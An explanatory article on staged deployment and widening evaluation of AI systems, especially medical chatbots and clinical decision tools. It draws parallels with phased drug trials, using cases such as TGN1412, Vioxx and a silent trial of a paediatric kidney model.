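# Staged deployment of AI systems with evaluation that widens at each stage

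## What staged deployment is and why the tests widen with the use

Staged deployment introduces an AI system in steps. A small group uses it first, usually under close supervision, and larger groups get it later if the evidence from the small group is good enough. In fuller versions, the evaluation widens as the group grows. Evaluators first ask whether people can use the system safely, then whether it benefits them, and eventually how it affects people and institutions over years. The approach is modeled on medicine, where researchers test a new drug on a few people before doctors give it to many. Health services have adopted versions of staged deployment, and so have the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

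Suppose a company has a chatbot that advises people on symptoms. Someone types that she has had a headache and a stiff neck since yesterday, and the chatbot lists possible causes and suggests what to do. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google researchers, works through almost the same case and identifies several ways the chatbot could fail. The list of causes may be wrong. The chatbot may miss a warning sign, so that a person who needs urgent care stays at home, or it may alarm a healthy person into panic. Its answer can also be correct and harmless but give her no practical idea of what to do next.

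### The basic terms

A *stage* is a period in which a defined group may use a system under set conditions while evaluators take specified measurements. For the chatbot, a stage might be six weeks in which fifty adult volunteers use it and a nurse reads every conversation the same day.

*Exposure* means how many people use the system, for how long, and with how much freedom and supervision. If the company removes the supervising nurse, exposure rises even though the number of users stays the same, which is easy to miss when tracking only the head count. The health company Alan changed both the number of users and the supervision when it introduced its medical chatbot Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) describes employees using Mo first, then a small share of members under specially trained doctors, then half of all members with every doctor on the advice service overseeing it.

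*Evaluation criteria* are the points on which the evidence must be favourable at a given stage, such as accuracy, harm to users, or benefit over current practice. The *gate* is the decision, based on that evidence, whether to widen, hold, narrow or stop use. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for hospital AI, calls for four things at every gate: acceptance criteria written in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure, and a record of unresolved risks. Even with these in place, someone has to decide what results are good enough. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, point out that calling a system "safe enough" is a value judgement, which measurement alone cannot settle.

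*Rollback* means returning users to an earlier version or withdrawing the system. Of the four possible outcomes at a gate, narrowing and stopping depend on rollback, so a company that cannot roll back can only go on or wait.

### More users, or more questions

Exposure and evaluation criteria can widen separately, though people often confuse the two. A company might release its medical chatbot to a thousand people, then to fifty thousand, then to everyone, and check at each stage only whether the service stays up and whether doctors rate a sample of answers as accurate. It wouldn't learn whether users who should have gone to hospital went. Releasing the chatbot in steps would still be worthwhile, because it would catch crashes and gross errors early, but each step produces only the evidence the company sets out to collect.

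Duke University's health system provides a mild real example. Its tool Scout uses a large language model, a program that generates text, to search and summarise patient records. From January to early July 2026, Duke extended Scout to further specialties such as psychiatry, cardiology and transplant medicine. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) lists the result of that step as 110 additional users in its table of deployment stages. Duke also wanted the specialists' feedback, and its security office was reviewing the tool before a broader launch. But the increase in users measures exposure to the tool and cannot show whether doctors with Scout understand their patients' records any better.

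Much of the writing on releasing general-purpose models also concerns access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews this work, including a scale by Solaiman that runs from fully closed systems through gradual release and hosted access to downloadable and fully open models. Each point on the scale is a different balance of control and openness. A developer can move from one end of the scale to the other without changing what it tests.

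An evaluation can also stage its questions without addressing the number of users, as *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) does. Practitioners first check how far performance drops between a benchmark (a standard test set) and data from the real setting. They move on to assumptions about outcomes only once that drop is small enough.

In practice, the questions that evaluations address seem to lag behind the use of the systems. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite a count in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered its wider context. The count stops at December 2023, so the shares may well have risen since.

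### Five stages for one chatbot

Before anyone uses the chatbot, the company can test it on written cases and then run a *silent trial*, in which it works on live cases but the people making decisions don't see its outputs. For example, it might draft replies to patients' messages to a nurse line while the nurses answer as usual. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a design for AI-assisted X-ray and scan reports, places a silent trial before any visible use and sets an amount of clinical exposure and a goal for each later phase. A similar plan for the symptom chatbot might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

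| Stage | Users | Main question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial user trial | Fifty adult volunteers; a nurse reads every conversation | Can people use it without coming to harm? | Reviews of conversations, missed warning signs, interviews with users |
| 2. Supervised pilot | Five hundred patients at two clinics, with clinicians on call | Does it work in an ordinary clinic? | Observation of patients and staff, delays, near misses |
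| 3. Controlled comparison | Several thousand patients; chance decides who gets the chatbot and who gets the usual phone line | Do people fare better with it than without it? | Differences between the groups in time to the right care, needless visits and harm |
| 4. Monitored wide release | Tens of thousands of people in several regions, with no clinician present | Does the benefit hold for all sorts of people, and which rare harms appear? | Reports of adverse events, hospital records, results by age, language and illness |
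| 5. Long-term real-world use | Anyone who accepts the ordinary terms, over years | What does it do to people's habits and to health services? | Repeated surveys of the same users, trends in consultations and staffing |

An *adverse event* is a harm that occurs during use, whether or not anyone has shown that the system caused it.

The tests at each stage repeat the earlier questions and add new ones, because a missed warning sign matters as much in stage 5 as in stage 1, and a new version of the chatbot can bring back a fault that the first fifty volunteers helped to remove.

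Stages 2 and 3 need opposite approaches, although they look similar from outside and a company in a hurry might want to merge them. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening* (2025) explains that a pilot is useful because its organisers can adapt as they go, without a rigid list of outcomes chosen in advance. For the same reason, its data are usually a poor basis for judging effectiveness, meaning whether a system works in ordinary use. If the company rewrites the chatbot's questions about chest pain in the third week, it is using the pilot as intended, but it can no longer measure the benefit cleanly.

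The company also cannot skip the pilot just because laboratory results were good. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic operator, watched its clinicians use an AI adviser and found that slow computer systems were delaying the advice, a problem that earlier testing had missed. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) places this kind of check in a real-world phase at a limited number of sites, where evaluators ask whether the system suits the clinic's routines and changes clinical decisions.

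Where one stage ends is partly a matter of taste. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues use three phases and put silent trials, pilots and staged rollouts all at the end of the second. They warn against reading the phases as a rigid sequence.

### Why start small, and why small is not enough

Starting small limits the harm a fault can do. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in a thousand, a trial with fifty people will probably hurt nobody, while a national launch will hurt a great many before anyone can react. A small trial is only part of the protection, because someone also has to be watching closely enough to notice the fault and have the power to act on it.

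A trial small enough that it probably hurts nobody will probably not reveal the fault either, which is the basic reason testing has to continue as use grows. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, note that small studies can miss harms with small effects, which may become visible only at scale. They add that people typically discover new kinds of failure once a system reaches the broader public, even after testers have deliberately tried to break it. Similarly, reports collected after the launch of the COVID-19 vaccines helped to expose a risk of heart inflammation, and the discovery led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

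Other harms depend more on how long people are exposed than on how many are. Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016), in *Editors’ Overview*, give asbestos and DDT as examples of dangers that materialised only after many years. A chatbot user could get a hundred reasonable replies and gradually lose the habit of calling a doctor, so the harm may not lie in any single answer. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, separate a model's immediate outputs from their secondary effects on everyday life and work, and from the tertiary effects that build up over longer periods, for instance on productivity. Their framework uses longitudinal studies, which follow the same people or places over time, to detect effects that a test of outputs would miss.

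Other effects appear only when many people use the system. Suppose the chatbot is slightly too cautious and sends 2% more people to emergency departments. Each of them loses an afternoon, but if half the country uses the chatbot, the longer queues may also delay treatment for patients who have never heard of it. A trial with fifty volunteers would add too few visits to cause such delays, even if it ran for ten years.

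Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation into three layers (the system's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on wider systems) and say explicitly that the layers have no chronological order, so evaluators can work on all of them at once. This seems right, and it means the table doesn't require evaluators to wait before studying wider effects. The company can ask the first fifty volunteers whether they would still have rung a doctor, and it can model the emergency queues before launch. The table places these questions at later stages because the evidence needed to settle them arrives only then, but a company that ignores them until stage 5 will have no earlier measurements to compare with.

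### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980, writing about technology in general. In a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he argued that while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its social harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are plain, control is slow and costly.

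As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects become evident as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. That embedding also makes the technology hard to change, which explains the bad timing. In the chatbot's first week, an engineer could change its advice on chest pain in an afternoon, but nobody would know that the advice needed changing. Five years later, researchers may have solid evidence that the advice delays treatment, but by then clinics will have closed their phone lines and patients will have come to rely on the chatbot.

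One response is to get better at prediction. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) thinks this is worthwhile but limited, since surprises will remain and forecasters tend towards thrilling, improbable scenarios such as "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. He prefers to treat introducing a new technology as a social experiment, done gradually, watching the effects and using them to improve both the technology and the way it spreads.

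Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions for such an experiment from three codes for research on human subjects, and several of these conditions amount to staged deployment. The people in charge should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They should monitor the experiment, be able and willing to stop it, scale it up consciously, and avoid locking society into the technology. The medical codes require a favourable balance of benefit over risk, but van de Poel asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. He argues that nobody can calculate a balance when some of the risks are unknown.

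Staging brings some of the knowledge forward to a time when change is still easy, but it does not resolve the dilemma. Effects that take five years to appear will take five years under any schedule. It is therefore important to keep change easy for longer, and Collingridge's advice on this is more useful than his dilemma. Genus and Stirling recount that he favoured small steps, several live alternatives, and technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct easily. On this view, rollback involves much more than software. If a health service shuts its nurse line as soon as the chatbot reaches stage 4, the chatbot becomes very hard to withdraw, even if an engineer can still switch it off in a second.

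### Why the approach suits systems with high benefit and high potential harm

Staging takes time and costs money, and not every system needs it. If the chatbot only suggested stretches for a sore back, the company could release it and fix complaints as they came. If it could do great harm and offered little benefit, the sensible course would be to refuse it. The symptom chatbot is a harder case because it might do great harm and great good. Immediate release would expose the whole population at once to an unknown rate of missed emergencies. Refusal would harm people such as a woman far from any doctor who would have learned from the chatbot that her headache and stiff neck could not wait, and no incident database would record that harm. Doorn and colleagues accept that conventional risk methods work poorly under this much uncertainty, but they deny that this justifies rejecting new technologies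 wholesale. Staging lets a company or a health service learn about the system's effects with limited harm and delay.

The obvious objection to staged deployment is the delay. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that evidence about sustained use should count in deployment decisions, but acknowledges that such research is costly and may hold back beneficial systems. It responds that the evidence required should be proportionate, with less needed for a tool that does one isolated task than for a persistent personal adviser, and that developers can test reversible safeguards while stronger evidence accumulates. This is persuasive for the chatbot, because the harm from a small stage stays roughly within that stage and the company can withdraw the service.

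Both of those conditions can fail. If a single user could do enormous damage with a system, limiting a stage to fifty users doesn't usefully limit the harm. And once a developer has let people download its model, it can't revoke their access as it could if it hosted the model itself.

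## How medicine tests a new drug in phases

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to test the drug on people without knowing for certain that it is safe. It does this in phases. A few dozen people take the drug in the first phase, and several thousand may take it in the last phase before approval. Researchers first look for a dose that people can tolerate, and later test whether patients who take the drug do better than patients who don't.

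### How the phases came about

In 1937 a US company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture as a syrup, which killed more than a hundred people. Congress responded with a 1938 law that required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The law did not require evidence that the drug worked.

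Thalidomide exposed the gaps in this arrangement. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe malformations in about ten thousand children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. It never reached the US market because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence too weak and held up the application. But the company that hoped to sell it had already given samples to more than a thousand American doctors as an "investigational" drug, with poor records of who took them. A 1962 law closed both gaps by requiring companies to prove effectiveness in well-controlled studies and giving the FDA authority over testing. In 1963, the FDA issued rules that divided human trials into phases.

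Cancer researchers already worked this way in the 1950s, when the US National Cancer Institute was screening thousands of chemicals and its doctors needed a cheap way to discard the useless ones. They looked first for a tolerable dose, then for any sign that tumours shrank, and only then ran a full comparison with existing treatment. In 1961 the statistician Edmund Gehan calculated how few patients the second step needed. If a drug shrinks tumours in 20% of patients, the chance that none of the first 14 responds is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. So if none of the 14 responded, doctors could drop the drug with little risk of rejecting one that effective.

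### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Suppose a company has developed a pill for arthritis pain. Its route would look roughly like this:

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Usual duration | Main measurements | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Is it reasonable to try this in a human? | None; cells and animals | One year to several | Poisonous effects, dose at which effects begin | The FDA raises no objection to the trial plan; an ethics committee approves it |
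| I | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 80, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Side effects at each dose, drug levels in the blood | A tolerable range of doses and enough data to design Phase II |
| II | Does it seem to work in patients? | Up to several hundred people with the disease | Several months to two years | Pain scores, common short-term side effects | Early evidence of benefit and a dose worth testing further |
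| III | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Several hundred to several thousand patients | One to four years | Pain and harms compared with another treatment | Approval by the regulator |
| IV | What happens in ordinary use? | Anyone whose doctor prescribes it | Years | Rare and late harms, effects in groups the trials left out | No further phase; the regulator can add warnings or restrict use |

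The table's aims and participant numbers for Phases I to III follow *Phases of an investigation*, section 312.21 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The section does not define Phase IV. It also sets no durations, so the table gives typical ones.

Before Phase I, the company has to choose a first dose of a drug that no human has taken. Toxicologists have traditionally found the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals, estimated the human equivalent and divided it by a safety factor. If the human equivalent is 200 mg and the safety factor is ten, the first volunteer takes 20 mg.

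*Dose escalation* then raises the amount step by step. In a design common in cancer trials, three patients take the lowest dose, and if none has an unacceptable reaction, the next three take a higher one. If one does, three more take the same dose, and a second such reaction ends the escalation. Patients with advanced cancer may accept this search for the highest tolerable dose because the drug might help them. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers early trials in the EU, treats the same search as inappropriate in healthy volunteers.

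By the end of Phase I, the company knows a good deal about the drug's side effects but very little about whether it treats arthritis. Phase II brings in patients to test the drug's *efficacy*, meaning whether it works under controlled conditions. The FDA's review also widens at this point. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) directs the agency to concentrate on safety when it reviews a Phase I plan, but to judge Phase II and III plans also on their scientific quality and on whether they are likely to yield data good enough for approval. Under the FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3*, the agency may also put a Phase II or III study on hold if its design is clearly too weak to meet its stated objectives. That seems right, since such a study would expose people to risk without producing the evidence it was designed to collect.

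### What makes a comparison fair

Phase III trials usually have a *control group*, whose members take an existing treatment or a *placebo* (a dummy pill), to show how patients fare without the new drug. Arthritis pain, for example, comes and goes, and people tend to join a trial when it is bad, so many would feel better a month later without any pill. Chance decides who goes into which group (*randomisation*). If doctors decided, they might give the new pill to healthier patients and make it look better than it is. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what, because hope affects how people report pain.

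The company also names its main *endpoint*, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded, before any results come in. Suppose the pill does nothing, and researchers compare the groups on twenty unrelated outcomes, counting as a success any difference so large that chance would produce it only one time in twenty. The probability of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a company that could pick its endpoint afterwards could claim more often than not that the pill worked.

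During a long trial, someone has to check whether the pill is hurting people, but investigators who saw the results might start treating the two groups differently. The usual solution is an independent *data monitoring committee*, a few clinicians and statisticians from outside the company who see the results for each group at set intervals. They can advise the company or other sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the decision. They normally work with *stopping rules*, which are conditions fixed in advance for ending or suspending a trial. Rules for stopping early because a drug seems to work require especially strong evidence, since a committee that looks at the data often enough will eventually see an impressive difference that is due only to chance.

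### Phases that run together

The phases may overlap, and for some drugs the boundaries between them almost disappear. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* (Emens, Butterfield and colleagues, 2016) describes the cancer drug pembrolizumab, whose first human trial began in 2011 to find a dose. So many of the first patients responded that the trial kept adding groups, until more than 1,200 people had taken part. The FDA approved the drug for advanced melanoma in September 2014 based on results from one of those groups, which had 173 patients, without waiting for a Phase III trial.

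This was an *accelerated approval*, in which the FDA approves a drug for a serious illness on early evidence and expects later trials to confirm the benefit. Patients with advanced melanoma had little time to wait for better evidence. The same haste would be much harder to justify for people with sore knees who already have several painkillers available.

### How often drugs fail

Most drugs that enter human testing never reach the market. Recent estimates are that about 52% pass Phase I, 29% of those pass Phase II, and 58% of those pass Phase III, so about 9% of the drugs that start pass all three. Other estimates, for 2005 to 2015, range from 5% to 14%. Success rates differ even more between diseases, at about 3% for cancer drugs and 33% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

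Phase II eliminates the largest share of candidates, usually because they fail to work as planned or prove toxic. Companies also abandon drugs that they no longer expect to sell, so not every failure reveals a danger. But every candidate had looked promising enough in the laboratory for someone to pay for human trials, so promising laboratory results are evidently a poor guide to what happens in patients.

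### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at a private research unit on the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital in London. The drug was an antibody that stimulates T cells, which help direct the immune system. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Six men received the drug and two received salt water.

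Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the hospital doctors who later took over the men's care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that the infusions were ten minutes apart and that the first severe headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after a dose. The men's immune systems were flooding their bodies with inflammatory signals. Within 16 hours all six were in intensive care, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one man lost his toes and some of his fingers, according to the NZ Herald.

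The dose had looked cautious because, at 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, it was a five-hundredth of what monkeys had received without apparent harm. Emens and colleagues trace the misleading monkey results to CD28, the protein that TGN1412 binds to. Monkey T cells lose this protein as they mature into the type that released the inflammatory signals in the volunteers, but human T cells keep it. Rodents were also a poor guide, because cells of this type build up through repeated infections, and laboratory rodents live in clean rooms.

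*First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* cites a later analysis that found the dose had occupied about 90% of the men's CD28 receptors. A safe first dose of a stimulating antibody would typically occupy far less than 10%. Emens and colleagues report that TeGenero's starting dose would have been 200 times lower if the company had based it on the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans, instead of the largest dose that seemed harmless in animals.

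The official British inquiry found that TeGenero's laboratory and animal tests met the regulatory requirements but did not predict a safe dose, according to *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*, an article from the news service Science|Business.

The timetable is harder to excuse. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes how the trial gained approval. An immunologist's letter to the ethics committee had mentioned the possibility of this kind of reaction and called the risk low. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the short gaps between doses. The information sheet told volunteers that the doses would be staggered "for practical reasons". Nobody meant to use the gaps to check on the previous man. Most of the others had already received the drug by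 the time the first man could have complained of a headache. If the researchers had waited a day after the first dose, they would have injured one man instead of six.

The inquiry, led by the immunologist Gordon Duff, made 22 recommendations, and the European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. The agency revised it in 2017 after one volunteer died and five others were hospitalised in another Phase I trial, in Rennes, France (*EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*, The Pharmaceutical Journal). Under the revised guideline, normally only one person in each group takes the active drug at first. Researchers watch that person long enough to see a reaction and review the data before anyone else in the group takes it. They also review each group's results before raising the dose.

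The European Medicines Agency also specifies minimum stopping rules for trials in healthy volunteers. Dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, such as a life-threatening one. It also stops if two people in the same group have reactions that are severe but not classed as serious. If a dose triggers a rule against increasing the dose further, researchers may not repeat it.

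The TGN1412 trial kept a dangerous dose away from hundreds of patients, but the researchers made the mistake of starting with a group when one person would have been enough.

### Harms that take longer to appear

Giving one person a tiny dose of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, and waiting a day would not have revealed its danger. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human one, and 43 patients had taken the drug for two or four weeks with no sign of liver damage on first examination. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes a longer Phase II trial at the US National Institutes of Health, in which one patient's liver suddenly began to fail in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants. Stopping came too late,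 probably because the drug had already become part of the DNA in the patients' liver cells.

The painkiller Vioxx passed all three phases. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and Merck sold it mainly for arthritis. Merck promoted it as easier on the stomach than older painkillers and ran a large trial, VIGOR, to measure the difference. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen, and Vioxx roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut. But 0.5% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports. If the two groups were equal in size, that is about twenty people compared with four.

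VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether the difference arose because Vioxx caused heart attacks or because naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The investigators suggested that naproxen was protective. Other scientists urged the FDA to demand another safety trial, and *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* criticises the agency for settling for precautions on the label. In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck for playing down the heart risk, according to ABC News' *Fast Facts on Vioxx*. New warnings appeared on the label in April 2002, and Merck continued to sell the drug.

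The answer came from APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial Merck was running to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. For the first 18 months the Vioxx and placebo groups had similar numbers of heart attacks and strokes, but after that the Vioxx group had more. The trial's data monitoring committee recommended stopping it, and on 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide. The FDA had not required the withdrawal, according to its *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

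By then over 80 million people had used the drug, and about two million were still taking it, according to KFF Health News' *Recall of Merck Arthritis Drug Vioxx Recall Leads to New Questions*. Nobody knows how many it harmed. APPROVe found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, and *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* applies that rate to every user to get a possible 1.3 million worldwide. This is almost certainly too high, because it treats people who took Vioxx for two weeks as if they had taken it for years. Graham and colleagues, cited in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, estimated on the order of 100,000 cardiovascular events in the United States alone, and even a fraction of that would be a very large number for a painkiller with several alternatives.

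The earlier trials gave so little warning partly because they largely left out the people most at risk. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* compares the trials with the records of arthritis patients aged 65 and over in Western Australia. In 2000, 68.8% of those prescribed arthritis drugs were also prescribed drugs for heart and circulatory disease, yet the Vioxx trials were designed in ways that gave such patients few chances to take part. A drug's efficacy in the patients a company selects can therefore be a poor guide to its safety in the patients who eventually take it. A trial of a few thousand people can also easily miss a harm that affects one in ten thousand.

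Reports from doctors and patients did not settle whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that over 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, and notes that such reports are especially poor at revealing an increase in a condition that is already common. When a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, her doctor has no particular reason to suspect the painkiller. A controlled trial eventually produced the decisive evidence, even though tens of millions of people had used the drug outside trials.

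The slow-acting harm explains only part of the delay. The FDA had the VIGOR results in June 2000, more than four years before the withdrawal. Merck's reporting also made the risk harder to see. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes another Vioxx trial whose published results omitted some participants' deaths, and whose first author later said Merck had written the initial paper. Phased testing depends on somebody being willing to act on an ambiguous warning, but the company with the most data also stood to lose the most, since Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003.

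### Studies after approval

Before Vioxx, the FDA could refuse to approve a drug, but once a drug was on sale, the agency often had to negotiate with the company for further studies or stronger warnings. A 2007 law gave the FDA the power to require both. The law also directed the agency to build a system for searching large collections of medical and insurance records, so it would no longer have to wait for doctors to report suspected side effects.

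Companies have often been slow to carry out the studies they are obliged to run after a drug is approved. The delays matter most for accelerated approvals, where the later trial is supposed to confirm a benefit that the FDA accepted on early evidence. Until the results are in, doctors prescribe the drug without knowing whether the benefit is real.

A study can run late even when the company acts in good faith. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, so recruitment can take years. But the company meanwhile earns money from the drug, and a disappointing result could end that income. Congress changed companies' incentives in December 2022, when it allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

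## How the drug-trial phases were adapted for AI

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), by six researchers at IBM, matches each phase of drug testing with a step for testing medical AI. It keeps the numbering from drug trials and adds a phase 0 for the work that comes before phase 1. It covers software that informs clinical or administrative decisions, such as a program that warns a doctor about a scan.

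| Phase | For a drug | For AI software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Develop the compound; test it in cells and animals | Find out what users need; check the data; measure the algorithm's accuracy; build a prototype |
| 1 | Find the dose; identify toxic effects | Tune the algorithm for its setting; test whether people can understand and operate it |
| 2 | Look for early signs of efficacy and for side effects | Have the intended users try it under controlled conditions; run a pilot; improve the design |
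| 3 | Compare it with other treatment in a large trial | Run a clinical trial against standard care |
| 4 | Watch for harms after approval | Watch for harms and falling accuracy after deployment |

Phase 0 includes watching staff at work before anyone designs an interface. It also includes measuring how well people already do the task, because without that baseline nobody can tell whether 90% accuracy is an improvement.

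### What replaces dose and toxicity

An algorithm usually has a threshold, which has to be set much as a drug's dose does. Suppose a program scores chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung and flags those that score above the threshold. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, a low threshold might catch 19 of them and raise 200 false alarms, while a high one might catch 15 and raise 30. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many false alarms doctors will tolerate before they start ignoring the program, so engineers can't choose it without clinical advice.

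Park and colleagues also treat the amount of information, its timing, and the way the program conveys its confidence as adjustable. The right amount of information may differ between users.

The counterpart of a drug's toxicity is harm from biased or wrong output, but correct output can also do harm if people misread it. Researchers can look for such harms by giving doctors invented cases and watching whether the program overloads them, interrupts their work or leads them to trust it too much.

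The parallel is fairly loose. Phase I of a drug trial is dangerous because volunteers take the drug, whereas engineers can tune a threshold on stored records without putting a patient at risk. Much of Park and colleagues' phase 1 is therefore closer to laboratory work. The step that calls for as much caution as a first human dose comes later, when a doctor first acts on the program's advice.

### Advice works through a person

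Unlike a blood pressure pill, which works whether or not the prescribing doctor understands it, a program that advises the doctor helps the patient only if the doctor acts on the advice. Park and colleagues therefore want phase 3 to compare people who have the tool with people who don't. Laboratory studies often compare the algorithm with the doctor instead, which doesn't measure the effect of giving people the tool.

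The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 of 100 cases right and a program gets 90 right. Both are right in 74 cases, both are wrong in 4, only the program is right in 16, and only the doctor is right in 6. When the doctor sees the program's advice, she switches to the right answer in 4 of the 16 cases and to the wrong answer in 5 of the 6. She now gets 79 cases right, one fewer than she did alone, even though the program is more accurate than she is.

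This also complicates the design of the trial. If each patient is randomly assigned to have the doctor see the tool's advice or not, what she learns from one patient may change how she treats the next. Park and colleagues suggest randomizing whole clinics or groups of users instead. They also list the *stepped-wedge trial*, in which every site eventually receives the tool but the sites start at different times, so a staged rollout can serve as a controlled comparison.

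### The silent trial

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a program but hides its output from doctors. Drug testing has no counterpart to this, because nobody can stop a drug from acting once a patient has taken it.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The team had built a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. They trained it on most of 1,643 kidney scans and tested it on the rest, where it scored an AUC of 0.90. AUC here is the probability that the model ranks a kidney needing surgery above one that doesn't. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients while doctors treated them as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model marked every kidney as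 needing surgery, including the 387 that did not.

The new patients were younger and more often had the right kidney affected, so the team first tried adjusting for age and side, which barely helped. The main problem was the image format. The model had been trained on JPEG files, but the new images were PNG files. Converting them to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. The original test could not have exposed this fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

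By then the team had used the silent trial's data to fix the model, so they needed new patients to test it fairly. In a second silent trial, the AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version. The version that accounted for age and side flagged 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery, but also nearly half of those that didn't.

Silent trials have two limits. Doctors who never see the advice cannot trust it too much, so the trial cannot reveal errors like the imaginary doctor's above. And in Toronto, the "correct answer" was whether the child eventually had surgery, so the trial could test whether the model's predictions matched the surgeons' decisions, but not whether those decisions were right.

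Other silent trials often measure even less. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. It also found no formal guidelines for running silent trials.

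Some practical steps are nevertheless quite well defined. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026), a US ethics board is expected to review the silent trial and determine whether the software counts as a medical device. Researchers must also test the software on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before the next stage. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project called CANAIRI is writing guidance, and that its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory. McCradden also worked on the kidney study, which is a good argument for requiring them. Its silent trial revealed, without putting any child at risk, that showing the model's first version to doctors would have been worse than useless.

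### The first live use

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a guideline for the small studies in which an AI system is first evaluated live. Vasey and colleagues call an evaluation *live* when the decisions made during it directly affect patients' care. They developed the guideline with 151 experts from 18 countries, and it lists 27 items that researchers should report.

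Many of the guideline's items concern the doctors, who count as participants in the study alongside the patients. Researchers should report how they trained the doctors, how often the doctors disagreed with the system and why, whether its advice changed their minds, and how their performance developed with practice. A drug trial has little reason to record most of this about the prescriber.

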